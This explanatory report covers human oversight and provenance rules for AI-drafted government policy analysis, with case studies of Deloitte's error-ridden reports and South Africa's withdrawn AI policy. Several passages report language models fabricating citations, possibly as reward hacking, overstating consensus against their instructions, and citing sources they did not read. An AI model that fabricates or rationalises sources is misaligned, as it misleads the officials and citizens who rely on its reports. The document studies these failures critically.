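# Human oversight and provenance requirements for AI-generated policy analysis in government

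## What AI-generated policy analysis is and what is asked of it

Policy analysis is written work that informs a government's choice: an evidence review, an options paper, an impact assessment, a summary of a public consultation, or the reasons a government gives for a rule. Officials now routinely produce part of this work with language models, AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that generate text from a prompt. Between October 2025 and February 2026, over 221,000 British civil servants took part in AI training that covered drafting advice and correspondence, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

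Three requirements recur in the rules for AI-generated policy analysis. The first is an audit trail, a dated record of the steps that produced a document. The second is provenance, which in its strictest form ties each claim in the document to a source. The third is sign-off, approval by a named official who takes responsibility for the content. All three have counterparts in older rules for automated decision systems, though those rules only partly fit policy analysis. These systems are software that makes, or helps an official make, decisions about a particular person or organisation, such as whether to approve a benefit claim.

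### One briefing, from question to decision

Suppose a transport minister asks whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets, and an official has a week to answer.

The official first narrows the question by deciding which streets and outcomes to look at and what to compare them with. A model can propose sub-questions and search terms in seconds. The minister can also skip the official and ask a model directly. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* welcomes the possibility of better-informed ministers but warns that they may grow attached to superficial talking points.

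The next step is to search for evidence. The UK Department for Business and Trade (DBT) built a prototype for this, described in its *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The prototype searches large databases of research papers, suggests themes and a structure for the review, and returns a table of papers with links. How much such a tool finds depends heavily on which papers it can open. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested whether five AI tools could find 102 known articles on a weather pattern. The best tool found 42, and the same tool found 82 when given a university library login. An official whose department does not subscribe to the transport journals would get less evidence, and might not notice this from the summary.

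The model can then read the papers and write up what they show together. People hope to save much of the time at this step. In the Behavioural Insights Team's 2024 comparison, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, two researchers reviewed the same question, and the one using AI tools finished in 23% less time. But PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025) reports that revising the AI-assisted draft took 27.5 hours, against 18.25 for the other. Only 4 of the 38 references appeared in both reviews. The AI tools used in that comparison are long out of date. Al Kalbani and colleagues had three 2026 tools write syntheses, which two expert reviewers assessed without knowing which tool had written which. The reviewers found the syntheses largely accurate but short on insight. All three tools overstated how far the literature agreed. One wrote of "absolute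 consensus", although the prompt had forbidden the word unless the sources demonstrated it.

Policy questions are usually less clear-cut than questions in meteorology. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried three kinds of tool on 19 evidence products for the UK Foreign Office in 2024–25. They found the tools promising for early-stage research but of limited use on complex, many-sided questions.

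A model can set out the options of a national limit, local discretion, heavier enforcement of the existing limit, or no change, with the costs and benefits of each. The danger at this step lies more in value judgments than in facts. Any ranking of the options depends on how journey times are weighed against injuries, and an official who does not examine that weighting may put assumptions into the advice that the minister would reject. The model can then turn the notes into a submission, the British term for a paper used to seek a minister's decision. The British government's AI Knowledge Hub includes guidance on prompts for this. In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that officials must read the draft for accuracy and check that all sources are verified, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026).

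During clearance, senior officials, lawyers and finance staff then read the submission and challenge it. A model can help here too, by looking for weaknesses in the draft. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office*, British officials who draft legislation use AI mostly to check and critique, while a lead human drafter stays responsible for the text. The minister then decides, probably based on a few pages and without opening any of the studies.

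### What each requirement guards against

Say the submission states that lower limits cut serious injuries by a fifth. Six months after the decision, a motoring group disputes the figure.

An audit trail lets a department trace how a figure got into an analysis. It records which tool the official used, what prompts and documents they gave it, what it produced, who edited the output, and who approved it and when. Without that record, nobody can reconstruct how the document was made if the official has changed jobs and the chat is gone. Even a complete audit trail doesn't guarantee that the figure is right, because the model may have invented it.

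Provenance guards against unsupported claims. The figure should lead to a named study, ideally to a page and a quotation, so that the motoring group can check it. A script can do some of this checking. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools for a table giving a supporting quotation and page for each article, then used a script to compare every quotation with the original. Two of the tools quoted word for word every time, and the third altered 7 of its 101 quotations. But the same tools classed between 40% and 79% of the articles that mentioned the topic only in passing as substantial discussions of it, an error that a quotation check cannot catch.

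Sign-off guards against a paper that nobody takes responsibility for, where the analyst blames the tool, the manager blames the analyst and the supplier points to its terms of use. In an example from New Zealand's guidance to its public servants, Digital.govt.nz's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, an official who summarises a document with AI asks a colleague to review the summary and doesn't publish until the checks are complete. The value of a signature depends on how carefully the signatory has read the paper, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt.

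### Fabricated citations and misdescribed sources

A fabricated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist. A language model writes references the same way it writes other text, by producing likely text piece by piece. Because references follow a rigid format (surname, year, title, journal, pages), a model can write one in the correct format even if it has not retained a particular study.

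Training can make fabrication worse. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) builds on Kalai and colleagues' argument that standard training and testing reward confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve open-weight models at successive stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models, which have learned only to predict text, to 56.7% after further training as assistants. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the assistants and lowered it slightly in the three base models. "Always cite your sources" is therefore a risky instruction for a model that cannot look anything up. It remains unclear whether the training reward causes the behaviour, since simply obeying the request would produce the same pattern. The models were also well below the current frontier, so the percentages are evidence about the mechanism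 but provide little evidence about today's products.

A fabricated reference looks credible because many of its parts are real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier finding that such references often pair real authors' names with made-up titles. Al Kalbani and colleagues found an invented article whose DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give to papers) belonged to an unrelated paper. Studies cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) also found that more citations make a text seem more credible, whether or not they support it.

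Citing a real source that does not support the claim is a different error, and checking that the source exists will not reveal it. For example, in *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but the model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

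Search has changed the balance between the two errors. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that, without search, the five models in its sample that were first released in 2026 still fabricated 35.3% of references. Al Kalbani and colleagues scored five searches run in July and August 2026 and found no invented references in them or in the syntheses. The invented article came from a sixth search, which they had excluded because it used the benchmark's own data. They tested only one small literature, so it is safer to conclude that invented references are rare with search than that they never occur.

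Misdescription has no single rate, because it depends on how hard the judgement is:

- On simple facts that had recently changed, Walters and colleagues found that 2.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's graded answers in ordinary web search cited a page that contradicted them.
- On how far an existing paper answers a new research question, Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found 34 of 43 claims of a near match to be wrong, in tests of frontier systems that included GPT-6 Astra. He had chosen questions that no earlier paper answered, which pushes the share up. Where a question differed from a published study in only one core part, such claims were mostly right.
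- On Thai court cases, the best models with a search tool cited many sections of law that the court had not relied on. Only 39% to 61% of their citations matched the court's, as Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, report.

The speed-limit briefing resembles Zyskind's task more than the PayPal question. The available studies will concern other cities, limits and years, and it is tempting to describe them as if they had answered the minister's question. Figures can be misapplied in a similar way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) counted 53 unsupported numbers in papers written by AI research agents, of which 47 were real values from the agents' own files attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run.

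Older measurements look worse and should not be used to judge current models. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims in frontier models' research reports, though the links nearly always worked. It tested models such as GPT-5.4, which has since been replaced, and counted a claim as failed even if the source simply didn't address it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by models from 2024 and 2025 had probably never existed. It separated these from dead links to pages that had once existed, a distinction worth making before accusing anyone of fabrication.

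More encouragingly, when Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. A department could add that step to its process cheaply.

### Deciding a case and advising on a policy

When a government makes a decision about a person, that person is notified and can ask for reasons, seek a review and appeal. Two scandals show why governments need rules for the software used in such decisions.

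Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights, and treated any mismatch with what they had declared as a debt. People with irregular work received demands for money they did not owe and had to prove the calculation wrong. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt raised this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to repay more than A$700 million.

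In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums, often over small paperwork errors. Its risk-scoring software used Dutch nationality as one factor in selecting applicants for checks. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

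Rules for automated decisions are designed for decisions that have a recipient. They provide for notice, an explanation, a human reviewer and a route of appeal. Canada's directive scales its duties to an impact level, which grades how seriously a decision could affect people.

Advice on a speed limit does not lead to a decision about a particular person. It affects every driver and pedestrian slightly, so hardly anyone could show that a bad paragraph in the submission had harmed them in particular. Under New Zealand's Official Information Act, a person can demand the reasons for a decision that affects them personally. Someone affected only by a general policy has to make an ordinary information request, which officials can refuse on more grounds, including the protection of free and frank advice. Courts, legislatures and journalists can still challenge a policy, but they first have to find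 the flaw.

Policy advice and decisions about individuals are not always easy to separate. Robodebt began as advice, and the royal commission that reported in 2023 found that the proposal put to cabinet had mentioned neither the income averaging nor the need for new legislation. People could appeal only after they had been issued a debt, which was too late to correct the advice cabinet had relied on.

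### The case for the requirements, and the objection to them

The most obvious justification for oversight and provenance requirements is accuracy. Models with search still misdescribe sources, and checking each claim against its source catches many of these errors. The second justification is accountability. Officials answer to a minister for their advice and the minister answers to a legislature, and neither can pass questions on to software. The third is the public's ability to contest reasons. This matters more for policy than for individual cases, because the published reasons may be all that outsiders have to work with. A model can write fluent reasons for almost any decision after it is made, and if those reasons played no part in the decision, critics who refute them have not challenged its actual basis.

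One objection to these requirements is that analysis is good or bad whatever tool made it, so reviewers should judge the paper in front of them. The Institute for Government comes close to this view when it notes that humans also make mistakes and show bias, and that checking a model's work resembles checking another official's. A practical objection is that demanding logs only when someone admits to using AI creates extra work for candid officials but not for careless ones, which gives everyone a reason to keep quiet about using it.

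The objection is right about the finished paper, since a claim about road injuries needs a source whether a model or a graduate trainee wrote it, and a provenance rule limited to AI text would be hard to defend. The objection is weaker when applied to how reviewers check. A precise reference from a colleague was fair evidence that somebody had opened the source, and a reviewer short of time could rely on that. A model's reference doesn't provide that evidence, as the PayPal answer shows. The statement may not even have come from the cited source. Walters and colleagues cite an experiment on one open model in which up to 57% of citations were rationalisations added afterwards. A reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote the draft will check it as they would a colleague's work, and will probably trust the references too much.

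## Deloitte's report for the Australian employment department

In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the software that penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report cited books that do not exist and presented invented text as a judge's words. Freedom-of-information (FOI) requests later made much of the correspondence public, so readers can trace how the errors got in and who could have stopped them.

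### The contract and the draft

The software runs the Targeted Compliance Framework. People on unemployment payments collect demerit points when they miss appointments or job-search tasks, and they can lose their payments temporarily or altogether. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter of the firm's two documents, reports that 641,135 people a month had such obligations in late 2024. Australia had already had one unlawful automated welfare scheme, Robodebt, and the department wanted independent advice on whether this system was operating as intended. It hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to compare the code with the legislation and the department's own policy.

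Deloitte also proposed using AI for part of the work. In a letter of 2 September 2025, included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, the firm said it had set out the tools and their risks, and that the employment department had agreed to one use. That use was analysing the system's code with a set of ChatGPT-based tools, which ran on the department's own cloud account.

The government-wide AI policy of the time only required each agency to put someone in charge of the policy and publish a statement on its approach to AI, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. Neither requirement applied to consultants. When the department later asked for money back, it cited professional quality standards and Deloitte's breach of its own policy on telling clients about AI. It didn't cite a contract clause on AI, which suggests that the contract had no general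 one.

The department checked the footnotes before publication. On 1 July 2025 an official sent Deloitte twelve "formatting issues", according to emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI*. Nine concerned broken links and three concerned page numbers, and a check of this kind would not catch an invented book cited without a link.

### The errors

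The final report carries the date 4 July 2025. In August Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of its sources looked wrong, and the *Australian Financial Review* put questions to the department and to Deloitte on 22 and 27 August. The errors were of several kinds:

- **Works that do not exist.** The report cited two invented books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. One of them appeared in six footnotes, each time with a different page range. The report also cited an invented article by Carolyn Adams on social security and an invented paper by Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor.
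- **An invented quotation.** The report quoted two sentences on the burden of proof from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading Robodebt case. It attributed them to "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders contain neither the words nor the paragraphs.
- **Wrong details for real sources.** The case number given for *Amato* belongs to an unrelated migration case. Another quotation came from paragraph 9, not paragraph 30. Elsewhere the report had the wrong committee, report number or year.
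- **A real source that may not support the claim.** Deloitte cited the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under a wrong title, in support of building the software in separate modules. The journalist pointed out that Carney's article argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature" and explained why modules would help to handle complex cases. That may be a good argument, but it doesn't show that Carney made it.

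The department then checked each reference and, in a spreadsheet, marked more than 40 entries for the final report as needing review, though many of these are small matters such as a missing co-author. The check was imperfect. The checker marked both references to an article by Carney as accurate, although the Statement of Assurance and the final report place it in different law journals. The checker also accepted a web address that ends with the name of the department's site, repeated with "+2" after it. This looks like source labels from a ChatGPT search answer that were pasted in with the text.

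### Two uses of AI, and the one that Deloitte disclosed

Deloitte's first explanation did not mention AI. On 22 August the firm assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and the reference list. It also asked an official to approve a press statement claiming that the content of each referenced article was accurate, but the official declined. Five days later the journalist sent a second set of questions, which showed that the invented quotation was in the body of the report.

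Deloitte gave its explanation in its letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which runs the panel of consultants through which the contract was awarded. It said that near the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform, MyAssist, for two further tasks. The first was to shorten a prepared summary of the *Amato* case. The second was to complete and format the citations, for which staff supplied a full list of sources, the draft citations and a style guide. Deloitte wrote that staff reviewed the output but did not catch every error.

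Deloitte had told Finance that the employment department knew the cause of the errors, but the department had not known. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, replied in a letter dated 8 September, included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*. She wrote that Deloitte had at no point attributed the errors to AI, and asked the firm to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee.

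The department published a corrected report on 3 October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, quote its new disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool chain based on "Azure OpenAI GPT-4o", licensed by the department and hosted on the department's cloud account. Deloitte had used it for code analysis, which the department had approved. Deloitte's own list of the changes does not mention disclosing the tools that had completed the citations. The corrected report therefore disclosed the use of AI that nobody had blamed for the errors, and Deloitte explained the other use only in correspondence. Rudge read the disclosure as a confession. He was right that AI had caused the errors, but Deloitte had traced them to the work on citations and the case summary rather than the code analysis.

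The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes on its website as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp found more than a dozen deleted references and footnotes, and a rewritten reference list.

Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised on 14 October and accepted in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, the firm had told Finance that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If staff skipped the review, the firm needs to enforce its rules, but if they carried it out and missed a dozen invented references, the rules are too weak.

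Finance had learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). It then wrote to every agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year, and asked the firm how it knew there were no similar undetected errors elsewhere. According to an article reproduced in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), officials told the Senate in December that Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had broken the supplier code of conduct. The article also reports that the partner responsible was leaving the firm.

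A breach of the code can lead to remedial work or a cancelled contract. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) notes that the regular reports to the Senate on consultancy contracts had so far shown no breaches. But those reports cover only contracts worth A$2 million or more, so the Deloitte contract would not appear in them whatever the investigation found.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again on 3 February 2026. Its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) attributes the update to "identified corrections" without listing them.

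### Whether the findings were unaffected

Deloitte said that none of the changes affected its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the report's substance had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on "a flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology".

Deloitte's claim is most convincing for the findings about the software, which the firm based on the code, internal documents and interviews with staff. If the tools that caused the errors were used only at the end, they cannot have shaped conclusions Deloitte had already reached. These findings also had outside support, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman had earlier found hundreds of payment suspensions unlawful. Rudge's stronger charge, that AI had done the core analysis, concerns the code work. None of the known errors comes from that work, but the released letters don't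 mention any outside check of it.

The claim is much less convincing for the parts on law and regulation. Deloitte had to judge whether a system complied with legislation, and the invented quotation stated a legal rule about who must prove a debt. In the Statement of Assurance, Deloitte listed a review of academic literature among its sources of evidence and gave two works as examples, the first of which was one of the books wrongly attributed to Crawford.

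The replacement references raise further doubt about whether staff gave the tools a complete list of sources. If they had, they should have been able to correct the footnotes from that list. Instead, on 22 August Deloitte offered a single book chapter, without page numbers, to replace all six citations of the invented book. To replace the article on social security, it offered one about the office of Australia's information commissioner, introduced by "Cf" ("compare"). This looks more like a search for support after the event than a recovery of sources the writers had used. The original list, prompts and output would settle this, but Deloitte's letters only describe them.

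Some of the errors were outside the references and the *Amato* passage. The Statement of Assurance converts 194,670 suspensions in a quarter into 48,667 a month by dividing by four instead of three. It makes the same mistake with demerit points. A person may well have made this mistake, and it understates the problem without changing its nature. But Deloitte's list of corrections includes no change to the figures.

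So the conclusions about the software probably stand, but some of the legal and regulatory argument lost its support. Deloitte gave a single assurance covering both. Jobseekers arguably had the most to lose from this. Before the errors came to light, the welfare council ACOSS had used the review to demand an end to payment suspensions in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025). Invented footnotes give anyone who dislikes such findings an easy reason to dismiss them. After a pause over unlawful cancellations of payments, the department planned to bring the penalty system back in stages from 26 October 2026, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*.

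### Signing off work made elsewhere

Most Australian agencies must buy this kind of advice through the Management Advisory Services Panel. The Department of Finance's *MAS Panel User Guide* (2025) defines the product as an intellectual output that represents the supplier's "independent view" and helps an agency make decisions. Independence is valuable here because a department reviewing the penalties it imposes has a motive to judge itself leniently. But it also means officials accept a document without seeing how it was written.

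The approved tools ran on the department's own account, where officials could at least in principle have inspected their use. MyAssist ran in Deloitte's private cloud, and the firm told Finance that this kept all prompts and responses confidential. This protects a client's data from outsiders, but it also means the client has to rely on Deloitte to find out what happened.

When the errors emerged, the department asked for Deloitte's "personal assurance" that someone would verify the corrected report, and later for a statement of how the firm had checked the citations. Deloitte answered that its chief risk officer had directed a comprehensive independent review, but it did not explain how the reviewers had checked the references. The department therefore had another assurance from the same firm but still could not see the work behind it.

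Jobseekers have a right to have a penalty reviewed, but no such right applied to Deloitte's report. Its errors came to light because an academic happened to know the literature.

### What a supplier must now disclose

In November 2025 the government published an AI plan for the public service. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that consultants on the advisory panel and the People Panel would have to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. Further model clauses would make consultants fully responsible for what they deliver, whether or not they used AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* set a deadline of the end of 2025 for the two panels and early 2026 for the government's standard contracts.

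The form for requesting quotes on the advisory panel is the Department of Finance's *Schedule 5* (2025). The agency must either consent to the use of AI or ban it. If it consents, the supplier must confirm whether it will use any AI system and, if so, provide the following:

| Subject | What the supplier must state |
|---|---|
| Systems | The name of each AI system, such as ChatGPT or Copilot |
| Purpose | How each will support the work, for instance in drafting or data analysis |
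| Extent | How large a part AI will play |
| Data | Which government information will go into the system, where it will be held and how it will be secured |
| Oversight | What measures will keep the use safe and responsible |

A notice in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/174* summarises the further duties that apply once the supplier wins the work. The supplier may use only AI systems that the agency has approved, must check the quality of their output, and must keep detailed records of their use. The agency can weigh the risks of AI when it compares quotes. The summary doesn't require an official to open any of the cited sources, and it doesn't mention the supplier handing over its records.

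These rules would have helped at only some points in Deloitte's case. The firm could have filled in the form honestly in December 2024 and still turned to MyAssist six months later. The rule on approved systems would have covered that later use, because the department had agreed only to the code analysis. Quality checks would have added little if, as Deloitte told Finance, staff had already reviewed the output. The records might have helped most, because a reviewer could have compared the tools' output with the list of sources and seen which references were new.

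The form has its own weaknesses. A note at the top makes its use optional, although Finance has told agencies to use the updated version. The form also defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or recommendations. That arguably includes modern search engines and translation tools, so a firm banned from using AI would find it hard to comply fully.

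The rules for agencies have changed too. In December 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released an updated government-wide AI policy, together with a tool for assessing the impact of AI projects and guidance on buying AI. Individual departments can go further. The Finance Department requires its staff to disclose AI use when the content significantly influences a decision or when people could reasonably mistake it for human work, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*. The second test would probably cover a footnote completed by AI, because it looks like any other footnote. In Britain, the UK government's *PPN 017* suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether they used AI to write their bids, which is separate from whether they used it in the work itself.

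### The same firm in Newfoundland and Labrador

A similar case came to light in Canada in November 2025. Deloitte had written a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, for about C$1.6 million, and journalists found that at least four of its citations did not exist. A retired professor listed as a co-author of one cited article called the article entirely fabricated, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

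The province used much the same defence as the Australian department. Brake (2026) reports in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the province's health department argued the work's lasting value lay in a model for forecasting staff numbers, which the false citations did not affect. This is a better argument than the Australian one, because a forecasting model can be tested against data without the literature review, but the argument still depends on where the model's assumptions came from.

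The two governments dealt with Deloitte differently over press statements. In Canberra, an official refused to approve Deloitte's statement. In Newfoundland and Labrador, emails that Brake obtained show that officials recorded Deloitte's approval of the government's own draft statement, then passed on a small edit the firm had requested. The health minister was not comfortable with the edited statement and wrote her own. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's review.

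A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, but the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company. Unlike accountants who sign an audit, the consultants who wrote this plan did not answer to a professional body, although both work under the Deloitte name.

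The contract is therefore the main means of control. The province introduced revised tender templates and submission forms on 15 January 2026, Canadian Accountant reports. Canada's federal purchasing department now requires suppliers to identify any use of AI in advance, according to Medicine Hat News (2025).

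## South Africa's withdrawn AI policy and the evidence on human reviewers

Deloitte's clients could not see how the firm had written its reports, whereas South African government officials produced their draft national AI policy themselves. The Cabinet approved the draft, which was published in April 2026 with at least six invented sources. The minister withdrew it 16 days later. Many people had approved the text, which raises the question of how well human reviewers catch AI errors.

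### The invented sources

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to comment. The draft ran to 86 pages, listed 67 references and described the drafting process as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based". It would probably have required organisations using AI to name an accountable person and keep meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

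On 24 April an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The next day the news site News24 reported that at least six of the references were made up. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, had searched for three of them, first himself and then with an AI tool, and found none. Stuff reports that some entries named journals that do not exist, while others named real journals that had never published the article. The editors of three real journals confirmed this to News24 about the articles attributed to them, according to The Next Web.

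Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In a statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations were included "without proper verification". He promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports.

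### Who had approved the text

Several accounts together show how the draft was approved. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that it had passed an official impact assessment and that every cluster of directors-general, the civil servants who head departments, had agreed to it. Michalsons dates the assessment to early February. TechCentral reported later that month that economic ministers and a Cabinet committee would consider the draft next. The ANC's *Statement on Minister Malatsi’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to "multiple layers of departmental review". The published notice gives the Cabinet's dates and the two final signatures.

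| Official or body | Date in 2026 | Form of approval |
|---|---|---|
| The department's own reviewers | Not public | Internal review, in several layers |
| Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System | Early February | Certificate |
| All clusters of directors-general | By 24 February | Agreement |
| Ministers in the economic cluster | Planned for March | Discussion before the Cabinet stage |
| A Cabinet committee | Planned for March | Consideration before the full Cabinet |
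| The Cabinet | 25 March and 1 April | Approval for public comment |
| Omega Shelembe, acting director-general | 9 April | Signed the foreword |
| Solly Malatsi, minister | 9 April | Signed the notice of publication |

Parliament's communications committee also heard a briefing on the draft on 24 February, but had no power of approval over it.

It would be odd to expect most of these people to look up journal articles. A director-general from another department checks a draft for conflicts with that department's work, and a Cabinet debates what the policy would do. Malatsi told MPs in May that his office "did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reports. In September he said more bluntly, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which became the title of Whitehead (2026). *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that he also described his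 feedback on the draft, from the first version on, as "very, very robust". Both statements can be true if the ministry argued about the policy positions and assumed the evidence was sound.

The ANC's parliamentary group blamed Malatsi, who belongs to a rival party in the governing coalition. The group argued that a minister may delegate drafting to a tool but remains responsible for the result. That is a fair principle, though ANC ministers also sat in the Cabinet that approved the draft.

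### The investigation

Moyo (2026) reports in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* that the department suspended two unnamed officials at the end of April as a precaution. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, the director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the two had since acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document. They had not disclosed this during drafting.

As a second explanation, Jordan-Dyani said the false references came from a Chilean document, translated from Spanish, that officials had used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the references had been copied from that document into the policy, she would not confirm it. Direct copying is unlikely, because the articles that the three editors disowned have titles about AI in South Africa, or in "emerging economies" with South Africa as the case, and a Chilean document would have had little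 reason to cite them. A model might have invented South African equivalents when someone asked it to adapt the Chilean text, but that is a guess. The prompts and outputs, if anyone kept them, would show what happened.

MPs worried that the two officials would become scapegoats. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and Jordan-Dyani denied looking for anyone to blame. She said the investigation was in its final stages, disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks, and the department meant to finish within 60 days. ITWeb still described the investigation as under way in mid-June, when the formal notice of withdrawal appeared.

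Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to advise on a new draft. Their tasks include recommending "verified, published sources to replace fictitious citations" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy*). Replacing citations this way carries the same risk as Deloitte's replacement footnotes, because a search for sources that fit an existing position will usually find some. The panel can also recommend dropping a position, which is better when the evidence for it does not exist.

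The department first aimed to publish the new draft in January 2027. *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the date has since slipped to March at the earliest and that the text will stay private until the Cabinet approves it. In November, officials told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026).

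A second Cabinet-approved document, a white paper on citizenship and immigration, had the same fault. News24 found problems in 102 of its 148 references, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026). The Department of Home Affairs suspended a chief director and a director, and hired a law firm to review every policy document since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, according to its announcement, *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*.

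Home Affairs kept its white paper and withdrew only the reference list. It argued that the text never cites the listed works, so someone must have added them afterwards. If so, the false references did not shape the policy, but they misled readers about the research behind it. Removing them leaves the white paper without a list of sources for its claims.

Both departments plan to make staff declare their use of AI. This relies on staff being honest, and Malatsi told MPs that a department also needs safeguards for when people do not disclose it.

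### What a spot check would have found

Suppose a document has 60 references, of which 6 are false, and a reviewer picks k of them at random and looks each one up. The chance that the reviewer finds no false reference is

C(54, k) / C(60, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The top line counts the selections made up entirely of genuine references, and the bottom line counts all possible selections. For five references the formula comes to 54/60 × 53/59 × 52/58 × 51/57 × 50/56, or about 0.58.

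| References checked | Chance of missing all six false ones |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 23 | 4.6% |
| 30 | 1.2% |

A reviewer who opens five references and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little. The reviewer must check 23, more than a third of the list, to bring the chance of missing all six below 5%.

The South African draft had 67 references. If exactly six were false, a random check of five would have missed them all about 62% of the time. But the draft went through six approval stages, not counting two known only from the plan. If someone at each stage had independently checked five references at random, the chance of all six people missing every false one would have been about 5%. It is far more likely that hardly anybody checked the references than that the reviewers were unlucky.

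Choosing which references to check helps more than checking extra ones at random. Of the 67 entries, 28 are submissions that companies, universities and public bodies made on an earlier version of the policy, and the department could have found those in its own files. Seven others are journal articles with a title in quotation marks, a volume and page numbers, but no link or DOI. Three of those seven are the articles that the editors disowned. A reviewer who started with these seven would have found a false reference by the fifth check at the latest, and probably by the second.

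Spot checks are also poor at finding rare errors. If only one of 60 references is false, the reviewer must check 57 to cut the chance of missing it to 5%. It makes more sense to check all 60, which software can do.

### Checking that a source exists and that it supports the claim

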